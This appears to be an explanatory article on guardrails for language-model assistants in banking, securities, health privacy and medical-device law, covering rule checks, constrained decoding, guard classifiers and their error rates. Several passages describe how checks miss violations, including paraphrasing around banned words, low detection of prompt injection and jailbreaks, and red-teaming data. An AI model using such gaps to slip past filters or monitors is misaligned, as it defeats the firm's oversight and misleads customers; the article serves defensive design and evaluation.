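# Controlling AI output in regulated domains: guardrails, semantic checks and platform governance

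## What is checked, where, and what the rules demand

Banks, hospitals, insurers and law firms use large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to write more of it) to answer customers and help staff. Many of these systems can now also take actions through other software, such as issuing a refund, booking an appointment or changing a record. Training makes wrong or forbidden answers less likely but cannot rule them out, and the law generally holds the firm responsible for what the customer receives.

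Firms therefore put guardrails around the model. A guardrail is any automatic check outside the model's own training that can pass, change or block an input, output or action, or escalate a doubtful case to a person. Guardrails enforce a policy, the written statement of what the system may and may not output or do. Any output or action the policy forbids is a violation, including a false statement where the policy requires accuracy.

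### One request and five places to check it

Take an invented bank with a chat assistant for its customers. Its policy for the assistant has four clauses:

- Refund an overdraft fee at most once in any twelve months.
- Refund no more than $50.
- Refund only when the account holder asks.
- Give no personal investment advice.

A bank customer asks an AI assistant to refund a $35 overdraft fee. She had another fee refunded seven months ago, so the bank's policy rules out this refund, but the assistant tells her the fee qualifies and calls the refund tool. The false answer and the payment it would trigger are separate violations. If the bank stops only the payment, the customer still has a written promise of a refund. If it corrects only the text, the money may still go out.

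Her message reaches the bank's application before any model reads it, so an input check can run there. The check could reject a question about which bond fund to buy, remove a card number the model doesn't need, or flag text meant to override the bank's instructions. Her message is innocent and should pass the input check, but a problem arises later.

Next the application assembles a prompt from the bank's instructions, the customer's message and perhaps some passages of the fee schedule. The model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each based on those before it. A check during generation can limit which tokens may come next, so that a refund amount is always written as a dollar figure, or it can read the partial answer and stop the model. But half a sentence is hard to judge, since "Your fee qualifies" might continue with "only if you have had no refund this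 year". And if the application shows the text as the model writes it, the customer may have read the bad part before the check reacts.

A check on the finished answer covers the whole text and can compare it with the policy, the fee schedule or the account history. It needs at least one of these sources because a false sentence such as "your $35 fee qualifies for a refund" can only be recognized as false by looking up a fact in a database. The customer has to wait, however, while the check runs.

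The next thing to check is the tool call, a model's structured request for software to do something. Here it would contain little more than the name of the refund function, an account number and the amount. Ordinary code can read those fields, look up the date of the last refund and refuse the refund. This is much easier than interpreting prose, but it controls only what the system does, so the customer still sees the false sentence.

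The fifth place is the platform around the assistant, which consists of the login system, the databases, the logs and often a gateway. A gateway is a service that all traffic to models or tools must pass through, so that one set of controls applies to it. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* describes an emerging design with separate platforms for data, models and agents (models that carry out tasks through tools). The data platform manages access to information, the model platform tests and tracks models, and the agent platform logs activity, limits what agents can reach and escalates some decisions to people. The article draws on interviews with 48 leaders at 28 organisations and argues that a separate set of controls for every application is unsustainable. Such interviews are good evidence of what firms find manageable, but they only weakly support conclusions about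 how many violations a design prevents. At the invented bank, a platform control might be a refund service that rejects any call not backed by the account holder's login, whichever assistant sent it.

### How often a check is wrong

Two rates describe a check's errors. The miss rate is the share of violations that it lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it stops or refuses to approve. Research papers often use the term "false positives", which can mean either error, depending on whether the positive result is an alarm or an approval. To know what a check will do in service, a bank also needs the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are violations before any check is applied.

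Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 50 are violations, a base rate of 0.5%. The bank installs a check with a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 2%. The check stops 40 of the 50 violations and lets 10 through. It also stops 2% of the 9,950 good answers, which is 199. Of the 239 blocks in total, 199 are mistakes, or about five in six.

With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

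*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

which here comes to 0.004 / 0.0239, or about 17%. The check is still useful. Among the 9,761 answers that reach customers, roughly one in 976 is now a violation, where it was one in 200 before. But 199 customers with a proper answer coming to them got a refusal or a delay, and if the bank escalates every block, its staff read 239 cases to find 40 real ones. People who see that many false alarms may start to wave cases through.

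Catching more violations barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. When violations are rare, even a small error rate on the many good answers can produce more false blocks than correct ones. If the miss rate falls by half, to 10%, the check stops 45 violations and still makes 199 false blocks, so about 18% of its blocks are correct. For half of the blocks to be correct at the original miss rate, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.4%.

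The same arithmetic explains why a check can look better in testing than in use. On a test set of 10,000 answers, half of them violations, this check would stop 4,000 violations and 100 good answers, so nearly 98% of its blocks would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, since the check's miss rate and false-block rate are the same. A bank cannot learn its own base rate from someone else's test, so it needs people to grade a sample of its real answers. At a base rate of 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 contains only about five violations, too few for a firm estimate. Using several checks in a row changes the totals again, by an amount that depends on whether they fail on the same answers.

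### What makes a domain regulated

Every firm has to avoid fraud and defamation. For AI output, a domain is regulated when the law also sets standards for what a firm may tell people, what it must disclose alongside that, or who may receive it. Separate duties to test, log and oversee AI systems concern how a firm runs them. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, a Bloomberg study, that legislators often write financial rules to be technology-neutral because they expect new technologies to emerge. A broker must therefore still follow the rules on customer communications when a model drafts them.

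General work on AI safety focuses mostly on harms such as toxicity, bias and misinformation, which matter in any conversation. AILuminate, a widely known benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also covers financial advice, and treats it as acceptable if the model adds a disclaimer. That is a sensible minimum for a chatbot open to everyone, but Gehrmann and colleagues point out that it may not match the rules for a financial business. Those rules also depend on who gives the advice and who receives it. In the United States, an investment adviser may owe clients a fiduciary duty, which requires it to put their interests before its own. A broker must act in the best interest of a retail customer without being a full fiduciary, and a looser standard of suitability applies to its dealings with institutions. A check based only on the wording of an answer cannot determine which standard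 applies.

#### Fair and balanced communication with investors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Its main rule on what they say, *2210. Communications with the Public*, requires every communication to be "fair and balanced" and to give a sound basis for evaluating the facts about a security or service. It bans false, exaggerated, promissory and misleading claims, as well as leaving out a material fact if the omission would mislead in context.

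The ban on omissions is hard to check automatically. A check that compares "The fund returned 9% last year" with the fund's records will pass the sentence if it is true. The sentence could still mislead, depending on which risks and costs the answer left out and on who is reading, since the rule also requires explanations appropriate to the audience. The invented bank's overdraft assistant is not a broker-dealer's service, and its fourth clause, which bans personal investment advice, is there partly to keep its answers well outside what this rule covers.

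Rule 2210 also classifies written messages by how many retail investors receive them within 30 days. Messages that reach 25 or fewer are correspondence. Those that reach more are retail communications, which a qualified supervisor must in most cases approve before use. Under that wording, an answer written for one customer and an identical stock answer shown to thousands fall into different categories.

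A seemingly simple ban can come to depend on context. The rule has long barred firms from predicting or projecting investment performance, with three exceptions: illustrations of mathematical principles, certain investment analysis tools, and price targets in research reports. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, approved a fourth, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). Firms may present projected performance or targeted returns if they have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the audience's likely finances and objectives. They must also give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where each projection came from.

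FINRA expects such figures to go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to the mass market. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*, state securities regulators had asked that retail investors receive projections only when the firm was recommending a transaction or strategy. None of the three conditions contains that tighter limit. The general content standards have not changed, so a projection that meets all three conditions can still be misleading.

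A brokerage could keep blocking all projected returns in its assistant's answers. That would be simple to run, but it would wrongly block every projection that the new exception allows.

#### Protection of health information

HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health records, prohibits health plans, most health care providers and the contractors who handle data for them from using or disclosing protected health information unless the regulations permit or require it. The general rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), permits disclosure to the patient and for treatment, payment or health care operations. The sentence "your potassium level was 4.0" may therefore be lawful on the patient's screen and a breach on her employer's, because the reader is different. Before most disclosures, the organisation must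 verify the identity and authority of a requester it does not know.

Information that identifies nobody falls outside the restriction. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online copy of the regulation, sets out two ways to reach that state. An expert in statistical methods can determine, and document, that the risk of identification is very small. Otherwise the organisation removes eighteen kinds of identifier, covering the patient and also relatives, employers and household members:

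- names;
- places smaller than a state;
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- web addresses and internet protocol addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints;
- full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

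Some entries give precise instructions. For example, the first three digits of a postal code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 inhabitants, and must otherwise become 000. The last entry is less precise, as is the further condition that the organisation must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. A note that a state's sitting governor had chemotherapy in 2025 contains no name, number or full date, but it still identifies the patient.

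Many disclosures must also be limited to the minimum necessary for their purpose. For routine disclosures, an organisation may set standard protocols in advance, which software can follow. For others, it has to develop criteria and review each request individually.

#### Information or medical device

In medicine the content of an answer can also bear on what kind of product the software is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be one. A statute of 2016 excludes some software of this kind, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation. Software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

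1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

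The third criterion matters most for a chat assistant. Software that makes such recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although separate FDA policies exempt some of this software from enforcement of device requirements. One of the agency's examples of a device is a program that calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient.

When software advises health professionals, the form of its output matters. A list of treatment options for a doctor to weigh can meet the third criterion, but a specific directive does not. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements. This exception may not apply when the decision is urgent. The FDA would not enforce the requirements for a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure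 and a blood test, but it would actively oversee the same program as a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely too heavily on automated suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias, because they have no time to consider anything else.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so filtering individual answers cannot change its status. A filter can, however, help keep a product within its intended use, for instance by stopping a hospital's general information assistant from telling a patient what dose to take.

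### Exact rules and judgement

A deterministic check, such as a pattern match or a few lines of code, always gives the same result on the same input and suits duties that a firm can write as exact rules. Duties that depend on meaning need a person or a semantic check, which assesses what a text means, usually with the help of another model. Each of the four sources of duty includes both kinds of duty.

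| Source of the duty | Can be an exact rule | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's policy | Date of last refund, amount, identity of the requester | Whether an answer amounts to personal investment advice |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Firm's name present; notice of payment if a testimonial cost over $100; assumed return of at most 10% a year in tax-deferral illustrations | Fairness and balance, material omissions, fit with the audience |
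| HIPAA | Removal of numbers with a fixed format; the postal code and age rules | Whether remaining details identify someone; what is the minimum necessary |
| FDA guidance | Whether the software takes medical images as input; whether its intended users are patients | Whether an output directs or merely supports; whether a doctor could review its basis |

The left-hand entries are harder to check with simple code than they look. Rule 2210 requires the firm's name to appear "prominently", which a search for the name cannot establish. The HIPAA list includes names, but they follow no fixed pattern and many are also ordinary words. Even the bank's first clause is ambiguous, because the twelve months could run from the last refund or from the fee it repaid.

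Deterministic checks can prove many violations in these fields, but they can seldom prove that an answer complies. Code can establish with near certainty that a paid testimonial lacks the notice Rule 2210 requires. But a communication that carries every required notice may still mislead, and so violate the general standard, which FINRA's *Communications with the Public* calls "principles-based" and which applies in addition to the exact requirements.

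## Fixed rules on wording, data and format

The simplest deterministic check on an answer is a list of phrases that the answer must or must not contain. Ordinary code can search a text in a fraction of a millisecond and log which phrase triggered the check. Because these checks are so fast, firms often run them before slower ones.

### Phrases, patterns and checksums

If the invented bank bans the word "guaranteed" to stop its assistant from making promises about investments, the check blocks "a guaranteed 8% return". It also blocks "returns are not guaranteed", a warning the bank would want customers to read, and misses "you can't lose money on this". Banning the longer phrase "guaranteed return" instead would reduce the false blocks but let more violations through.

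Required phrases are easier to enforce because code can add them. If every answer about fees must link to the fee schedule, the application can add the link after the model responds. Searching the output for a required phrase makes sense only when the model has to determine whether the phrase applies.

A regular expression matches text by its format rather than its exact wording. For example, it can require three digits, a hyphen, three digits, a hyphen and four digits. Guardrails AI, which publishes an open-source library of output checks, gives a telephone pattern that accepts 123-456-7890 and rejects 1234-789-0000. It rejects the second number because the whole string must match. A privacy check has to find numbers anywhere in a longer text, where the same pattern would match the last twelve characters of the rejected string, 234-789-0000.

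For payment cards, a pattern of sixteen digits also catches order references and parcel numbers. A checksum removes most of these. Card numbers follow the Luhn formula, which works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled or not. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10.

In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which contribute 8 and 14. The other eight 1s contribute 8. The sum is 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the sum would be 31 and the number would fail.

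Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised the checksum formula in the 1950s to catch typing mistakes. It detects any error in a single digit and almost any swap of two adjacent digits. Only one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a privacy check can use the formula to rule out about nine in ten unrelated sixteen-digit numbers. If the assistant's answers contained 1,000 order references of that length, the pattern alone would flag all of them, while adding the checksum would reduce the false alarms to about 100. But if a customer mistypes one digit of her card number, the number fails the test, and the check lets through a string with fifteen correct digits. American social security numbers have no check digit, so a search for them can use only the layout and nearby words.

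Names follow no fixed pattern, so software finds them by named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks the words that refer to people, places or organisations. In one example from Guardrails AI, a detector replaces John Doe's name and email address with placeholders. A pattern could have found the email address, but finding the name takes a statistical judgement. A fixed version of such a model will normally mark the same sentence the same way each time, as a rule would. But nobody can tell which names it will miss by reading its contents, so the bank has to measure that on its own text. The platform can use the same detectors to mask data before a prompt reaches the language model.

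### Checking a format, then enforcing it

Model output that other software will read needs a fixed structure. A common choice is JSON, a text format made of named fields. A schema lists the fields, their types and their allowed values. The bank could require a refund record with an account number, an amount between 0 and 50, and a decision that is "approve", "decline" or "escalate".

A validator checks the finished record and either accepts it or reports errors, in which case the application can prompt the model again. In the Guardrails AI library, the new prompt includes the error message, and the developer sets the maximum number of attempts.

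*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that retrying preserves the model's own distribution over valid outputs if each attempt is a fresh random draw from the same prompt. But there is no limit on how many attempts this may take. If 90% of outputs are valid, three attempts all fail one time in a thousand. If only 20% are valid, all three fail about half the time. Adding an error message to the prompt should improve those odds, but the result about the model's distribution no longer applies because the prompt has changed.

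Constrained generation prevents invalid output instead of rejecting it. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the basic method: at each step a parser reads the partial output and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. Every other token gets probability zero, and the software rescales the rest so that they sum to one. With *s* for the text so far, *v* for a possible next token and *p* for the model's probability, an allowed token gets the new probability

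*q*(*v* | *s*) = *p*(*v* | *s*) / *Z*(*s*)

where *Z*(*s*) is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives 60% to "35", 30% to "thirty" and 10% to "50", and the field accepts only digits. Then "thirty" falls to zero, "35" rises to 60/70, or about 86%, and "50" to about 14%. Provided that the model reaches the end before its length limit, the output will fit the grammar.

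Constrained generation produces valid outputs, but at different frequencies than if the bank sampled the model freely and kept only the valid ones. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, except that a string starting with 0 must continue with 0s. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Suppose a model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability. Sampling freely and discarding invalid strings would produce each valid string 1/17 of the time. Constrained generation produces 00000 half the time, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the grammar then allows only 0s.

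The distortion arises because the method checks whether a valid ending exists and ignores how likely the model was to reach one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from *s*, ends with a valid output. The next token should then have probability

*p*(*v* | *s*) × *h*(*sv*) / *h*(*s*)

where *sv* is the text with the new token added. In the example *h* is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a 0, so the probability of starting with 0 comes to 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32), which is 1/17 as it should be.

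At the bank, this distortion could reverse a decision. Suppose a field accepts only "approved" or "declined", and the model would have written "appears ineligible" without that restriction. If its first token is "app", it can only finish the word as "approved". Listing the permitted values in the prompt makes this less likely, because the model gives little probability to other wording.

Nobody can compute *h* exactly for a real model and grammar, but Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the correction from the parser's state. They tested it on grammars for logical expressions and database queries. By a standard measure, the corrected outputs were on average four to five times closer to the right distribution than those of plain constrained generation, and generating them took at most 25% longer.

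### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Developers have worried since 2024 that requiring a format harms a model's reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) recounts that an early study by Tam and colleagues found larger losses with stricter formats, while a later causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing asking for a format in the prompt with enforcing it during generation, since developers who want JSON usually do both.

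*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. The study gave six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, problems in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy but used about twice as many tokens.

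Three newer commercial models in the same study lost little or no performance when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics when the software enforced XML, another structured format, because it wrote placeholders where the calculation should have been. This did not happen with JSON. A bank therefore needs to test the exact setup it will run. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) likewise treats the result as a property of the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator together.

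More recent results favour enforcement. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models and found that, with the same prompt and format, enforcing the format kept accuracy the same or improved it. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, one model's accuracy did not improve when the software enforced only the format, but rose by 17 points when the schema also required exactly four letters.

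The two studies count errors differently. Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if software couldn't read it in the required format. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, scored zero on school mathematics when asked for JSON and 86.7% when the software enforced it, because almost none of its unenforced outputs were readable. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from malformed output before scoring it. Unreadable answers are failures for a bank whose software must read the record, but recovering them is a fairer way to test whether a format harms reasoning. Under both scoring methods, enforcing JSON does little damage to most models' results.

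Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a given line of reasoning, enforcement cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer. The new probability is the old one divided by the product of the *Z* values at each step, none of which exceeds 1. If the bank's decision field offered only "approve" and "decline", it would have no correct option when the account history failed to load, so the schema above includes "escalate".

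Enforcement can also slow responses. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as usual to respond on school mathematics, though Özgü and colleagues describe the overhead of current tools as minimal.

### Dialogue flows and validators

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, lets a developer constrain the course of a conversation, whereas a schema constrains a single output. The developer writes flows in a language called Colang. In a flow for the bank, the system might look up a customer's last fee refund when the customer asks for another. If the last refund was less than twelve months ago, the assistant explains the rule and does not issue a refund.

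Even a fixed rule about refunds depends on the system recognising that the customer is asking for one. Colang flows match on canonical forms, which NVIDIA defines as simplified paraphrases of what someone said, such as "user asks for fee refund". According to NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a language model first works out the canonical form of each message. In the guide's example, this step took one model call, 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens for the greeting "Hello!"

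*NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit, explains that the model writes the canonical form itself, guided by examples from the developer, rather than choosing from a closed list. According to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), the toolkit finds the most relevant examples by converting the message into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and looking for the nearest stored vectors.

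The refund flow is deterministic once it starts, but it starts only if a semantic check recognises the message as a refund request, and that check can miss some. "Can you take that $35 off?" will probably reach the flow. "I thought the first one was free" is the same request in context, but the model may label it as a general question about fees, in which case the twelve-month lookup never runs. The bank can measure the miss rate by labelling a sample of real messages and counting how many reach the right flow.

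Each validator in Guardrails AI checks a piece of text or a field, regardless of what the conversation has been about. The developer chooses what happens if the check fails. The options include asking the model again, removing the faulty field, returning nothing, and repairing the text by rule before checking it again.

Automatic repair can do harm. In an example from the library's documentation, a validator improves "damn you!" by removing the offensive word, which leaves "you!". The same repair applied to the bank's ban on "guaranteed" would turn "returns are not guaranteed" into "returns are not". For more complex uses, Guardrails AI's *Error remediation* recommends raising an exception when a check fails, so that the developer's own code takes over. The bank's code could then send a standard reply or escalate.

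### Paraphrase, intent and false records

A model that is barred from using certain words can still express the same idea in others. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words during generation and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". The best model's accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 85.8%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filtering, because the model can still answer without the prohibited words. But it is a problem for a bank that wants to prevent investment advice, because a model that cannot write "you should buy" may write "many people in your position choose" instead. Retrying with an error message that names the banned word may prompt this kind of rewording. Because the experiment supplied the substitutes, it doesn't show how often a model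 would find its own.

The opposite difficulty is that the same wording can express different intents. A customer asks how to add her name to her father's account. She may be arranging his care or preparing to take his money, and nothing in her wording shows which. The bank needs other evidence, such as her father's consent.

The third failure is a well-formed record with false content. The assistant in the refund example could fill in "approve" and 35, and every schema check would pass. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from source material into JSON. The models followed the schema almost perfectly, but the best model got only 83.0% of individual values exactly right on ordinary text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American",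 so the models made fewer false statements than those figures suggest.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders each, giving them a menu and its allergens. With the provider's schema mode on, every output was valid, but the strongest model produced the exactly correct order in 81.3% of cases and the weakest in 2.0%. Li separately counted dangerous errors, where a model accepted an order when it should have refused or asked a question, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. With schema mode on, the strongest model made no such errors, while the weakest made one in 41.7% of cases. Schema mode reduced these errors in the two smallest models but made no significant difference in the other two. The menu was small and the customers were invented, so the percentages won't carry over to a bank, but a bank can still follow Li's advice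 to check the content of a valid record against its own data before acting on it.

### A test of writing more rules

When rules miss violations, the natural response is to write more rules. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested how well this works for the actions of AI agents, such as shell commands, database queries and changes to cloud settings. Policy engines apply such rules in practice. Yang distinguishes lexical threats, which a fixed string reveals, from semantic threats, where a harmless and a harmful action can look the same.

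The experiment started with 170 existing rules. Yang wrote an additional pack for cloud and software-deployment systems while looking at development examples of the same kinds of threat, then tested it on 189 actions held back from that work. A second person had labelled those actions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well. A verdict counted as correct only if it exactly matched the label (allow, warn, send for review or block). The table gives the percentage correct.

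| Category | Yang's label | Existing rules | With added pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that leave lasting access | Lexical | 73 | 77 |
| File-system settings | Mixed | 50 | 58 |
| Cloud access and secrets | Mixed | 40 | 70 |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52 | 65 |
| Software build and deployment | Semantic | 36 | 48 |
| Software packages | Semantic | 50 | 50 |
| Monitoring | Semantic | 59 | 59 |
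| Databases | Semantic | 29 | 29 |
| All | | 48 | 56 |

Yang concludes that the added rules left every semantic category unchanged and that the limit is structural. The table supports a weaker claim, because three semantic categories did not change but two others with the same label gained 13 and 12 points. The pack was also more useful than the overall score suggests. The share of dangerous actions that the rules allowed or only warned about fell from 52.9% to 33.3%, and the share of harmless actions that they flagged did not increase.

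The experiment also doesn't prove that better rules were impossible in the three categories where results did not change. Yang correctly argues that when two actions are the same string, no rule that reads the string can separate them. A language model reading that string couldn't separate them either, yet the best model judge in the study scored between 78% and 86% in those categories, so it must have used differences in wording, parameters or context that the rules did not use. One person wrote the pack, the categories average fewer than 24 actions each, and Yang was also proposing the system that was meant to outperform the rules.

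The experiment included no text answers, so its results can't be used to estimate how well rules would check a bank's chat assistant. Pattern matching is probably harder on prose, because there are many more ways to phrase a promise than to write a working command. Other requirements for text, such as including a notice, depend only on wording and suit rules well.

Yang's argument about identical strings does apply to a sentence such as "Your fee qualifies for a refund", which a rule can judge only if it also reads the account history. The hard part is turning free prose into a claim that code can look up. For refunds, the bank can avoid that step by having the model fill in a record, checking it against the account, and sending the customer a sentence that staff wrote in advance for that outcome. This works because a refund request has only a few possible outcomes. Staff can't write sentences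 in advance for every question a customer might ask about a fund's risks.

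## Trained safety classifiers and what they miss in specialised fields

Nobody can list every sentence that amounts to investment advice, but a model trained on labelled examples can judge new sentences. A guard model, or guard, is a language model trained to classify text instead of holding a conversation. Well-known families that anyone can download include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's AEGIS. They are trained on harms such as violence and hate speech, and they have done much worse on violations specific to finance and law. Guards trained for those fields do better, although their tests are easier in some ways than a bank's real traffic.

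### From a list of categories to a score

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the guard a prompt with four parts:

1. an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's;
2. a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a description of what each one covers;
3. the conversation;
4. the output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the numbers of any violated categories on the second.

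The first version had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The verdict is a single token, so software can use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1.

Meta's staff labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and used three quarters of them for training. To teach the guard to follow the list of harm categories in its prompt, they took some harmful examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". They then tested the guard on data that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. Putting OpenAI's categories in the prompt improved the results slightly, and adding two to four examples of each improved them further. Inan and colleagues concluded that prompting alone can effectively adapt the guard to a new policy. But the new policy was close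 to the old one, since OpenAI's categories also covered hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

The guard in *ShieldGemma* (2024) gets one rule per prompt and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates it. With *y* and *n* for the probabilities of the two tokens, the score in the paper's own tests is

*y* / (*y* + *n*)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 24% and "No" 56%, the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 0.3. Checking a text against all six of ShieldGemma's harm types takes six prompts, and the highest of the six scores becomes the overall score. The extra prompts give a firm a separate score for each rule, so it can be stricter about some than others.

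Most guards don't explain their verdicts. Only three of those that *TRACE* (2026) evaluated do, so a compliance officer reviewing a block usually has only a category number to work from.

### Where to set the threshold

The firm picks a threshold and blocks every answer that scores above it. Suppose three of the bank's answers contain investment advice and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, while three that only explain what a bond is score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 misses one violation and blocks no good answers. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three violations but also blocks a good answer. No threshold avoids both errors, because one good answer scores higher than one of the violations.

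In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) let annotators mark ambiguous texts as "Needs Caution". They then trained two versions of Llama Guard on the same data, a defensive one that treats those texts as unsafe and a permissive one that treats them as safe. They scored both by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of violations caught and the share of flags that are correct, which is 100 for a perfect guard. The defensive version scored 85 on their own test set and the permissive one 76, but on OpenAI's test set the defensive version scored 68 and the permissive one 77. On a measure that doesn't depend on the flagging threshold, the two were equal on the first set and almost equal on the second, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a text as unsafe.

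A classifier's score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of a violation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the most accurate guards it tested, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates than its own model. Guards that reason before answering can be even less reliable. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that one such guard for images and text gave 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1, which left nearly no room to adjust the blocking threshold. With the false-block rate held at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch violations.

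Even a carefully tuned threshold can drift in service. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter tuned for a false-block rate of 1%, which sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, it sends 750.

### Four guards on financial questions

Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg tested whether general guards could protect a financial service. They first wrote a list of risks for investment firms, brokers and the companies that sell them technology. The table gives the categories they tested and the share of violating inputs that two of the guard set-ups flagged, even if for the wrong reason.

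| Category | What it covers | Llama Guard 3, default prompt | ShieldGemma, expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | Sensitive business information that is not public | 14% | 24% |
| Counterfactual narrative | Claims built on a false premise | 16% | 26% |
| Defamation | False or unverified statements that harm a reputation | 5% | 15% |
| Discrimination | Discriminatory wording or effect (10 examples) | 0% | 20% |
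| Financial services impartiality | Advice on what to trade, price forecasts, suggested brokers | 32% | 73% |
| Financial services misconduct | Insider information, market abuse, bribery | 37% | 55% |
| Irrelevance | Topics outside finance, including medical or legal advice | 11% | 7% |
| Offensive language | Vulgarity unsuited to business (46 examples) | 15% | 50% |
| Personally identifiable information | Addresses, account numbers, health conditions | 41% | 41% |
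| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | Attempts to override the system's limits | 17% | 20% |
| Social media headline risk | Violence, weapons, drugs and other embarrassing topics | 26% | 42% |

Two further categories cover risks specific to a jurisdiction or a product. Gehrmann and colleagues deliberately left these for each firm to define, because the same output can be normal business for one firm and a violation for another. For example, an investment adviser sells advice, but a software vendor whose chatbot gives investment advice may unintentionally become an adviser.

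The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, engineering and finance tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. The events produced 10,400 inputs (5,898 unsafe) and 7,340 outputs (772 unsafe). Most were labelled by at least three trained annotators, with the final label decided by majority vote. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no guard should flag.

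Each guard ran twice, once with its developer's default prompt and once with a prompt expanded to describe the financial categories. Each cell below gives the default result first and the expanded result second.

| Guard | Unsafe inputs caught | Unsafe outputs caught | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7%, 2% | 1%, 0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22%, 23% | 12%, 13% | 0.2%, 5.2% |
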